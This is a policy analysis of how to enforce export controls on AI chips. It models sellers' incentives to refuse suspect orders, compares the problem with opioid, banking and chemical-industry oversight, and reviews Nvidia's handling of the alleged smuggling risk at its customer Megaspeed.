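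Refusing the order becomes more profitable than filling it when the chance of a penalty, *p*, exceeds half the profit margin. With a 70 percent margin, that threshold is 35 percent. If *p* stays at 10 percent, the fine would have to reach $700 million, which is seven times the value of the order and far above the civil maximum.

The result depends heavily on who is selling. The table compares four sellers, each with an order that would normally cost $100 million and a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine. The server maker's margin is an assumption. The reseller's premium comes from The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, in which an industry executive said intermediaries sold banned chips for 30 to 50 percent above the usual price.

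| Seller | Profit lost by refusing (*m*) | Expected fine (*pF*) | Refusing pays once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer with chips to spare, 70% margin | $70 million | $20 million | 35% |
| Chip designer with a queue of equally good buyers | About zero | $20 million | About zero |
| Server maker, 10% margin | $10 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Reseller who can charge a smuggler 40% extra | $40 million | $28 million | 14% |

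The second row gives the industry's best reply to the model. When chips are scarce, a seller that refuses a suspicious order can sell the same chips to the next buyer in the queue at the same price. Refusing loses the seller almost no money, so even a small risk of a fine makes it worthwhile. If Nvidia is in this position, the usual complaint that it puts profit before security is mistaken, at least about any single order.

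How well it describes Nvidia today is uncertain. Demand is strong. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But a company that can expand supply that fast won't be dividing up a fixed stock for long. Chips refused to one buyer probably go to another within a month, but over two years Nvidia could have made chips for both, so *m* rises back towards the full margin. A seller that refuses one order from a large customer may also lose that customer's other orders. C4ADS cites press reports that one such customer, Megaspeed, which denies smuggling, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

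Scarcity also doesn't discourage the reseller in the last row. A smuggler pays extra because he can't buy from honest sellers, so the reseller gives up $40 million by selling to an honest buyer. Several intermediaries may have to share that premium, but the expected fine of $28 million assumes that BIS can collect from a small firm abroad, which is doubtful. If Nvidia polices its direct customers well and the resellers below them gain by selling to smugglers, most of the smuggling will move down the supply chain.

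The server maker's row shows a weakness in the model. Its thin margin means that a server maker should refuse suspect orders even at a fairly low risk, yet the largest case so far concerns people affiliated with Supermicro, a server maker. The model treats a company as if one person received all the gains and bore all the losses, but a sales manager whose pay depends on closing orders has different incentives from the shareholders, who would bear the fine.

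### Reputation, export bans and rewards

A company linked to smuggling can face investigations and political scrutiny as well as fines. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, but it has had to run an internal investigation, and in April 2026 it received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission, Fortune (2026) reported. House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days before his Senate hearing, according to Mollman. At that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The prospect of such oversight may worry a company that wants to avoid new regulation more than a fine would.

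Bad publicity has a weaker effect on sales, because customers who need Nvidia's chips have few alternatives. Nvidia's revenue kept growing during a year of smuggling stories, although its latest results cover a period before the most damaging reports of November. A $200 million fine would equal less than four hours of its revenue.

An export ban, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists alongside fines in *Penalties*, could completely change this calculation. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, and Caro notes that customers headquartered outside the United States bring in less than a third of its revenue, so losing them for one quarter might cost about $25 billion. In the $100 million example, refusal would be more profitable if getting caught carried a 2 percent chance of such a ban. BIS's legal power is therefore enough to deter Nvidia if the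 company believes there is even a small chance that BIS would use it. That is hard to believe, because banning Nvidia's exports would hurt the government's own AI policy and much of the stock market, though a smaller company has more reason to fear a ban.

*It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, takes the incentive problem as given. It says chip companies have put profits ahead of compliance, which it calls "a rational decision", and proposes much higher penalties and public naming of offenders, as in banking. It also calls for companies to audit their customers' customers. Higher fines would help, but under the model, raising *p* seems to matter at least as much. Tripling either the fine or the chance of a penalty has the same effect on the expected cost, but only raising the chance also finds more chips.

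Governments could also reward companies for making diversion easier to detect. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposed that companies in high-risk countries should receive no more than 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, while chips with approved security features would keep the existing limit of 1,700. Sellers would then gain sales by adding those features. The 1,700 limit belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS soon stopped enforcing, but the same bargain could apply to the licences BIS now requires for Malaysia and its neighbours. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) suggested a milder reward, faster customs clearance for chips shipped to Malaysia with anti-diversion features. Both rewards have the advantage of applying to every honest sale, whether or not anyone catches a smuggler.

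### Why it can pay not to look

The model so far assumes that the seller already suspects the buyer. In practice, the seller has to pay to find out. Suppose one buyer in fifty is a smuggler and a thorough check costs $200,000. The seller then spends $10 million for each smuggler it finds. That is worthwhile if it avoids an expected fine of $20 million, but not if *p* is 1 percent and the expected fine is $2 million. So even a company that loses nothing by refusing an order, because it has a long queue of customers, may decide not to check.

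The knowledge standard adds to the problem because, for resold chips, it makes *p* the chance that someone discovers the diversion multiplied by the chance that investigators can then prove what the seller knew.

Suppose the chance of detection is 25 percent, Epoch AI's median guess. If the seller asked no questions, investigators might have a 4 percent chance of proving knowledge. Then *p* is 1 percent and the expected fine on the $100 million order is $2 million. If the seller checked the buyer, recorded its doubts and shipped anyway, the chance of proof might be 80 percent, which raises *p* to 20 percent and the expected fine to $40 million. If it checked and then refused the order, it would lose $70 million of profit. Asking nothing is by far the cheapest option. The 4 and 80 percent are invented, but the ranking stays the same as long as checking the buyer leaves a paper trail and asking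 nothing doesn't.

The ban on self-blinding and the published red flags are meant to prevent this, but they work less well against a competent front company, which shows few warning signs until somebody investigates.

Even if investigators could always prove knowledge, *p* would rise only to 25 percent in this example, short of the 35 percent at which refusing becomes more profitable. So if Congress abolished the knowledge standard, a seller with a 70 percent margin would still profit from suspect orders unless someone also found more of the diverted chips.

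Companies in other industries sometimes monitor their business partners without a legal duty to do so, because their own money is at stake. The online law journal Jotwell, in a review of Van Loo's article, gives the example of a bank that monitors a borrower because illegal activity could reduce the value of the bank's collateral. A chip seller has no such stake once the buyer has paid. It might have one if it leased the chips or took payment over several years, because it would then want to know where its property was.

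### Which secrets does an enforcer need?

Companies have sound reasons for keeping sales records private. A competitor that saw Nvidia's customer list could approach those customers, and one that saw its prices could charge less. The records can also expose customers' secrets, since the number of chips a company buys reveals a good deal about its plans. But an enforcer needs only some of the kinds of information that count as trade secrets.

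| Information | Why a company keeps it private | What an enforcer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and discounts | Competitors could undercut them | Seldom needed, though a large premium can be a warning sign |
| Chip designs | Competitors could copy them | Not needed to trace a chip |
| Serial numbers | A complete list reveals sales volumes | Matching a chip found in China to a sale |
| Buyer's name and owners | Competitors could poach the customer | Applying the ownership test and finding the next link in the chain |
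| Location of the chips | It reveals the customer's plans and creates a security risk | Checking that the chips are still there |

Companies can keep prices and designs private with almost no harm to enforcement. Buyers' names are harder, because they are commercially valuable and investigators need them, so the dispute should be about who may see them. If sellers had to report serial numbers, buyers and locations to BIS in confidence, officials could trace a chip without revealing this information to competitors. Under such a rule, BIS could have looked up the serial numbers when Bloomberg published its findings about Shanghai. Instead, the public learned that a customer in Malaysia had bought the system but not who the customer was, because Gigabyte declined to say.

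The government already receives much of this information in confidence for licensed sales, which since November 2026 have included sales to most foreign-owned buyers in Malaysia. If BIS can keep the name of a buyer in Malaysia confidential, it can probably do the same for a buyer in Vietnam.

Companies can report chips' approximate locations. Burga says a check based on how long a chip takes to answer a signal places it only within an area tens to hundreds of miles across, which is enough to distinguish Johor from Shanghai but reveals little about a customer's building. Companies can also share serial numbers without sharing prices or contract terms. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that if BIS accredits outside auditors, it could give them access to the relevant export filings through a secure platform instead of publishing the filings.

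Confidential reporting doesn't remove every objection. A single database of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target for Chinese intelligence, and BIS works with outdated technology. Confidentiality also has exceptions. In November 2026, for example, Congressman Mast published licence figures for the approved Chinese buyers. Foreign customers might reasonably worry about what the US government would do with a map of their data centres, and buy elsewhere. These risks justify collecting little data and guarding it well, but they don't justify leaving the only usable records with companies that may profit from not examining them.

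Secrecy can also hide what companies are able to do. Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff privately told him they could implement the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry association had called those measures "potentially infeasible". Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

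The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to report potential diversion, as the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* explains. This could give a company more reason not to investigate, because it would have to report any potential diversion it found but will have little to report if it never looks. A routine report of every large sale avoids this problem, because the seller files the same facts whether or not it suspects anything.

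Reports of suspicion would still be useful for refused orders, which leave no sales record. BIS could warn other sellers about the buyer without revealing who refused the order. To encourage such reports, Congress could promise that BIS won't use them as evidence of what the seller knew, if the seller also held the shipment. Without that condition, a company could report its doubts, ship the chips anyway and keep the $70 million.

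## What happened when other industries had to watch their own sales?

American drug distributors and banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades. The chemical industry promised in 1989 to improve its own conduct, with no real penalty for companies that broke the promise. The results in all three industries help show what AI chip sellers might do under similar rules.

### Opioid distributors and the Drug Enforcement Administration

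Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, every company or doctor that handles a controlled drug must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers and distributors must report suspicious orders and must not fill them. The regulations define these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders "deviating substantially from a normal pattern". Manufacturers and distributors also report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to the DEA, including oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin. The DEA therefore has reports of suspicious orders and a record of who sold what to whom, both of which BIS lacks for most AI chip sales.

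Even so, more than 300,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 2000 and 2017, a figure that includes deaths from heroin and other illegal drugs. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the sales records arrived too late to be of much use. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA often waited a year for complete figures. The records also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners had detected in 949 fatal overdoses in Florida since 2015.

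The DEA did even worse with the reports of suspicious orders. It set up a central database for them in 2008, but the regulations required companies to send reports to local field offices, which never uploaded them. The database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. All eight had broken DEA rules before and had signed agreements to report to headquarters. When the reviewers asked for the other reports, the DEA could not find them.

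Drug distributors had little reason to watch their own sales closely because, like chip sellers, they lost a sale whenever they refused an order. The regulations let each company decide what counted as unusual and did not require it to explain its suspicions, so standards varied. Each distributor also saw only its own sales, so a pharmacy that split its purchases among several distributors could look ordinary to each.

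The distributors' trade association put much of the blame on the DEA, which had "consistently raised production quotas", according to Chain Drug Review's *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*. The DEA sets annual limits on how much of each opioid manufacturers may produce, and its oxycodone quota more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2013. A distributor could reasonably infer from this that the regulator considered the growth in sales legitimate, but a national quota does not explain why one small pharmacy would need an enormous order.

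The DEA was also slow to act on the cases it found. It could stop a company or doctor at once with an immediate suspension order, but from 2013 it rarely did. Under the slower procedure, the accused could keep operating during the case, and the head of the DEA took about ten months on average to decide after a judge's recommendation. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted that most major cases against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on suspicious-order reports or the lack of them. The reporting duty therefore did more to help the government punish companies afterwards than to stop shipments.

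Later settlements addressed some of these faults. In 2022 the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, completed a settlement worth up to $21 billion over 18 years with most states. They had to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their sales data, so a pharmacy can no longer hide its total purchases by splitting them among the three. They also had to stop sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders.

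### Banks and their millions of reports

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Unlike a chip seller, a bank has a legal duty to run an adequate compliance programme, so prosecutors can charge it for running a bad one without proving what it knew about a particular customer.

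Government examiners also routinely inspect these programmes. Each year between 2015 and 2018, they cited violations at about 23 percent of the banks they supervised, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) findings reported in regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Only a small share of the violations involved weaknesses in the compliance programme itself.

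Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million cash reports.

It is hard to tell how much these reports help. About one in ten investigations by the tax service's criminal investigators might not have started, or might have started later, without the banks, since 11.7 percent began with a report, nearly always a suspicious-activity report. FinCEN notes that the main suspect had at least one report on file in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, but this is a weaker measure because about two-thirds of the suspects had a cash report, which anyone who deposits a lot of cash will have.

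Investigators make much less use of the cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of those filed through FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023. If the $10,000 reporting threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports each year since 2014.

According to MeriTalk, law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a suspicious-activity report was useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which kinds to send. A bank risks a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction but hears little about reports that waste investigators' time, so it has good reason to report too much.

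FinCEN can also ask banks directly about suspects. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent them 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per suspect. This let investigators find accounts across thousands of banks without a central list of every customer. The law also lets banks share their suspicions with one another, but only about 1.4 percent of suspicious-activity reports mentioned such sharing.

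### TD Bank and Schneier's argument

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate compliance programme. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow even as profits and risks did. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing its transactions.

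TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department almost $1.9 billion and to accept an independent monitor for three years. JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024) lists a further $1.3 billion for FinCEN and $450 million for a bank regulator. The Justice Department's share alone was nearly three times what the networks had moved. But by then, regulators and the bank's own auditors had been raising concerns about its monitoring for about a decade.

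In *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, Bruce Schneier, Andrew Kidd and Celine Lee argue that chip companies should follow banks' approach to compliance. They write that large banks often employ thousands of compliance staff because the banks expect "massive fines" if they fail to comply. Schneier, Kidd and Lee want chip companies to expand their compliance teams, give risk officers a place in top management and have senior leaders review progress regularly.

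They cite TD Bank's penalty as an example of what keeps banks careful. But TD Bank had a compliance programme that looked adequate on paper and neglected it for years, so the case supports their call for heavy penalties better than their confidence in compliance departments. They rely on fines and bad publicity to make companies build such departments, whereas banks have a legal duty to maintain them and face regular inspections. To make chip companies resemble banks, Congress would probably need to create a similar duty and pay for the inspectors.

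A reader commenting on *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, the essay's repost on Schneier on Security, objected that cheap chips carry no identifying code and are practically impossible to trace after they leave the factory. The objection is reasonable for the simple parts found in Russian weapons, which the essay also discusses, but AI servers have serial numbers.

The comparison with banks dates back to at least 2023, when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that companies renting out computing power check their customers as banks do.

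### Responsible Care and voluntary promises

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

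King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each plant, they subtracted the emissions expected for its size and line of business from its actual emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

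Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not helped.

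The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could truthfully have reported great progress, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme was not responsible for it. A rise in the number of suspicious orders Nvidia blocks would call for the same caution.

King and Lenox contrasted the programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute had few members, they competed less with one another, and it could turn to a government regulator with real power. It twice gave the regulator its own assessments of a plant, and once the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

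Responsible Care later improved. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King described newer research showing that, after changes to the programme, participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic chemicals. He also reported that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. A company can therefore profit from promising to regulate itself even if it doesn't keep the promise.

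### When companies keep their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

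Regular inspection of a whole industry is different from threatening one company, so the finding about threats need not conflict with King and Lenox's call for penalties. A company facing a specific threat may make a promise mainly to end the threat. This is a modest reason for doubt about Nvidia's new compliance posts and board committee, which Huang described to senators who were already considering tighter oversight. It is only modest because the evidence comes from factories and air pollution.

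*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases afterwards, and that regulators inspected them less. It found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean records, but none among plants with worse records. On this evidence, it would be sensible for BIS to treat a first disclosure from a careful exporter as a good sign, but to keep inspecting exporters that have broken the rules before.

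### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

The table compares AI chips with the two industries that had to report on their customers.

| | Opioids | Banking | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports, or could report | About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors | About 335,000 banks and other filers | One dominant designer, a few large server makers and distributors, many small resellers |
| Can officials identify a single item? | No, the DEA counted quantities | No, one dollar is like another | Yes, by serial number |
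| Power over a suspicious customer | The DEA can suspend a pharmacy's registration | Banks can close the account | BIS can blacklist a foreign reseller, but its owners can start another company |
| Independent signs of failure | Overdose deaths | Few | Few, unless someone finds the chips in China |

In some ways AI chips should be easier to monitor than drugs or money. Smugglers need large quantities, so BIS could set a high reporting threshold and receive far fewer reports than banks file. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If sellers had filed one report for every 100 of them, the total would be about 220,000 reports. Even if every chip had been sold four times, there would be fewer than a million, compared with 21.5 million cash reports in a single year.

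Serial numbers would make these reports more useful than the DEA's sales records. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposed that sellers register each sale with BIS under a unique ID, so that officials could check a random sample of chips later. BIS could also follow FinCEN and send all the main sellers the serial numbers of chips found in China, or the names of a suspicious company's owners. Sellers could use a clearinghouse like the opioid distributors' to share warnings about customers they refused. These measures would help little if BIS left the reports unread for a year, and the DEA's experience suggests that might happen without more staff and better software.

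Foreign resellers are a harder problem. The DEA registers every pharmacy that handles opioids and can shut it out of the market, but BIS does not register the companies that resell AI chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk, American officials have said the Russian and Chinese militaries can set up a shell company in "mere days", while discovering the smuggling can take years. FinCEN also exchanges information with a network of 182 financial intelligence units worldwide, while BIS depends more on the goodwill of individual governments.

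The other major difference is that China's government wants the chips. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so Chinese police have no reason to investigate. An American investigator who traces opioids to a pharmacy can demand its records, but one who traces a chip to Shenzhen usually has to rely on the records of the last company outside China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, reached the Chinese company Huawei through shell companies and intermediary design firms. TSMC missed the connection even though it is a sophisticated company with few customers compared with a bank.

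## What did Nvidia do about Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips for data centres in South-East Asia. American investigators are trying to find out whether it sent some of them to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and prosecutors had charged nobody in the case by early December 2026.

Two House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath on 2 December 2026 and released a 183-page transcript five days later, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). His answers describe in unusual detail how a chip company checks on a customer.

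### A new customer with billions to spend

Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its founding, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed has reportedly acquired at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including over 136,000 AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

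Megaspeed didn't look like a buyer of that size. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, traced its business listings to a data centre in Malaysia, but also to a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. The article also reported that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal.

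Reuters later obtained 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That figure overstates what Megaspeed spent on chips, because it also includes deposits and loans, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains. About $300 million of the total came from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

Some of the largest entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Apex's deposits came to $3.6 billion, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They covered 1,055 computing systems, or about $3.45 million each. That is close to the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, so the deposits may have been for roughly 76,000 chips. The documents don't establish who used the computing power or whether any hardware entered China, according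 to *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026). Alibaba says Apex has never broken American export rules.

Megaspeed bought much of its hardware from server makers. One was Aivres Systems, a California company linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia therefore depended partly on other companies to know how many of its chips Megaspeed had.

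### The review in 2023

Teter testified that Nvidia's 2023 review of Megaspeed "did not find any red flags", though he had not taken part in the review. A committee aide pointed out that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

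The lack of revenue is fairly easy to excuse, because a new cloud company has nothing to rent out until it buys chips, and BIS did not publish its list of red flags for AI chips until May 2025. The change of owner is harder to excuse. Nvidia needed to know who was behind the company and where the money would come from, and ownership by a shell company left both unclear.

An initial review is also weak evidence about a customer that later buys billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Nvidia had reasons to look again by late 2024, when it knew that the Commerce Department was checking chips already shipped to Megaspeed. Teter testified that American authorities also asked for records about Megaspeed around that time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

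In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by Commerce and Justice (Department of Justice, 2026). Teter nevertheless told the committees that nobody had raised a concern about diversion. Officials can make a routine check on a large customer without suspecting it, but Nvidia should have asked whether such a broad request for sales records reflected a concern about diversion.

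### Crates that nobody opened

Nvidia could not look up where Megaspeed's chips were. Teter said Nvidia's products have no "inherent tracking mechanism" and compared them to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers don't know where they all end up. The comparison fits a customer who buys a few chips at a time better than it fits Megaspeed, which was buying systems that cost millions of dollars each for a limited number of data centres that Nvidia could visit.

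Teter said customers have since enrolled over 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking software. That is a modest start, given that Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired more than 136,000.

Nvidia sent staff to inspect Megaspeed's sites in 2025, but its general counsel, Teter, testified that in October a team could not complete its check at one site in Malaysia. The team reported that it could not open the crates because, according to Megaspeed, the Malaysian government was carrying out its own inspection. Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, adds that the authorities reportedly wanted the equipment left in place. Teter then ordered a block on sales. "I wanted our people to be able to get in there and see everything," he said, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).

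Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a slightly different account on 3 December. He said customers often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Malaysian officials can settle this point by saying whether they were inspecting the site. If they were, Megaspeed had a good reason to keep Nvidia out that day, though not permanently.

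Teter acknowledged that Nvidia had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. Failing to check every chip is not a serious fault in itself, because a random sample can reveal large-scale diversion. Suppose a warehouse holds thousands of crates, and smugglers have emptied a tenth of them or replaced their contents with replicas. If inspectors open 30 crates at random and test what is inside, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one bad crate. If only one crate in a hundred is bad, they would have to open about 300 for a similar chance.

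A fairly small inspection can therefore expose large-scale diversion if the inspectors choose the crates, but even a long one may find nothing if the customer chooses them. An inspection also can't account for crates that arrive later or chips that leave the next day.

When the committees asked about missing chips, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee presented this as evidence of questionable standards. But 50 chips are worth a little over $2 million and are far too few to train a leading AI model. A customer with 136,000 chips could easily lose track of that many through poor record-keeping.

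Whether the number of missing chips is worrying depends on how many the inspectors looked for. Fifty missing out of 100,000 could be a clerical error, but fifty missing from a random sample of 1,000 would suggest that Megaspeed had lost nearly 7,000. A company that decides before an inspection how many missing chips would be cause for concern is less likely to explain away an awkward result.

### What Nvidia said it had found

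In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to Teter, Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia's team from opening crates about a month earlier. Nvidia may have returned and finished the inspection in between. If it didn't, its statement was much more confident than the inspection justified.

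In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and that the missing hardware was there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. It had also told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed might have moved its servers or rented the space through another company. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

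Nvidia also gave American officials an incomplete count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, a shortfall equal to more than a third of all the chips Megaspeed is said to have acquired. An inspector using a list with the same gap could find every chip on it and still miss a very large diversion.

Teter's testimony suggests an innocent explanation for the gap. He said Nvidia often knows who a server maker's customer is, but "not 100 per cent" of the time, and knows much less about the customers of cloud companies. Nvidia could still have compared its count with the server makers' invoices before giving the count to investigators.

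### When did Nvidia stop selling?

Nvidia, its executives and the government have given conflicting accounts of when it cut Megaspeed off.

| Who gave the account | When sales stopped | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Justice departments, November 2026 | June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the month after the records request |
| Nvidia spokesman, November 2026 | June 2025 | The ban covered all sales and shipments and was still in place, apart from parts that Commerce allowed |
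| Tim Teter, December 2026 | October 2025 | He ordered the block after the failed inspection and could not recall one in June |
| Jensen Huang, December 2026 | Could not confirm a date | He learned of the block "quite a bit later" |

Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million. According to every account that gives a date for the cutoff, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

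The October date makes the November imports easier to explain, because a server maker might already have shipped the goods. If Nvidia banned all shipments in June, the chips arrived five months later, and a server maker probably sold or shipped them during the ban. The Reuters documents also include an $804 million order for GB300 hardware from a supplier linked to Inspur. Its value is close to that of the November imports, but they may have come from a different order.

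Inquisitr reported that Teter was "certain" about the October block. He said Nvidia had not told the government about a block in June and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". The dates could be reconciled if Nvidia imposed a partial block in June and a full one in October, but its spokesman described the June ban as complete. Teter, as Nvidia's top lawyer, should have known about a complete ban on its largest customer in the region. Nvidia presumably has dated entries from its no-sell list, which would resolve the discrepancy.

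Nvidia has also given different reasons for the decision. In a call in the summer of 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call who spoke to Bloomberg. In his testimony, he gave the failed inspection as the reason. Both could have played a part, but Nvidia's own checks led to the block only if the failed inspection was a reason for it.

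Teter and Huang also disagree about what Huang knew. Teter testified that he told Huang about the block "right away" and that Huang accepted it. A day earlier, Huang had told the same committees that "nobody asked me" and that he did not recall knowing the reason. He also said Megaspeed was a small customer by then. That might be true of its direct purchases from Nvidia, but it is hard to reconcile with $787 million of imports in one month.

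### A no-sell list the server makers didn't see

A no-sell list stops Nvidia from selling to a customer directly. Server makers can still sell to that customer unless Nvidia tells them about the listing, or finds out who the final customer is and refuses to supply the chips. Teter testified that Nvidia does not automatically notify server makers when it adds a company to the list, and that it did not tell the government it had blocked Megaspeed. Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. Since November 2026 it has blocked other companies in Alice Huang's network, but Teter indicated that it may not have told server makers about them.

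This is a basic weakness, because a server maker with Nvidia's chips already in its warehouse could sell them to Megaspeed without knowing that Nvidia had found a problem. Nvidia may have legal reasons for caution, since a company that circulates a list of customers it distrusts could be sued for damaging an honest business. But Nvidia could have told the few server makers supplying Megaspeed that it had been unable to complete an inspection, without accusing anyone of smuggling.

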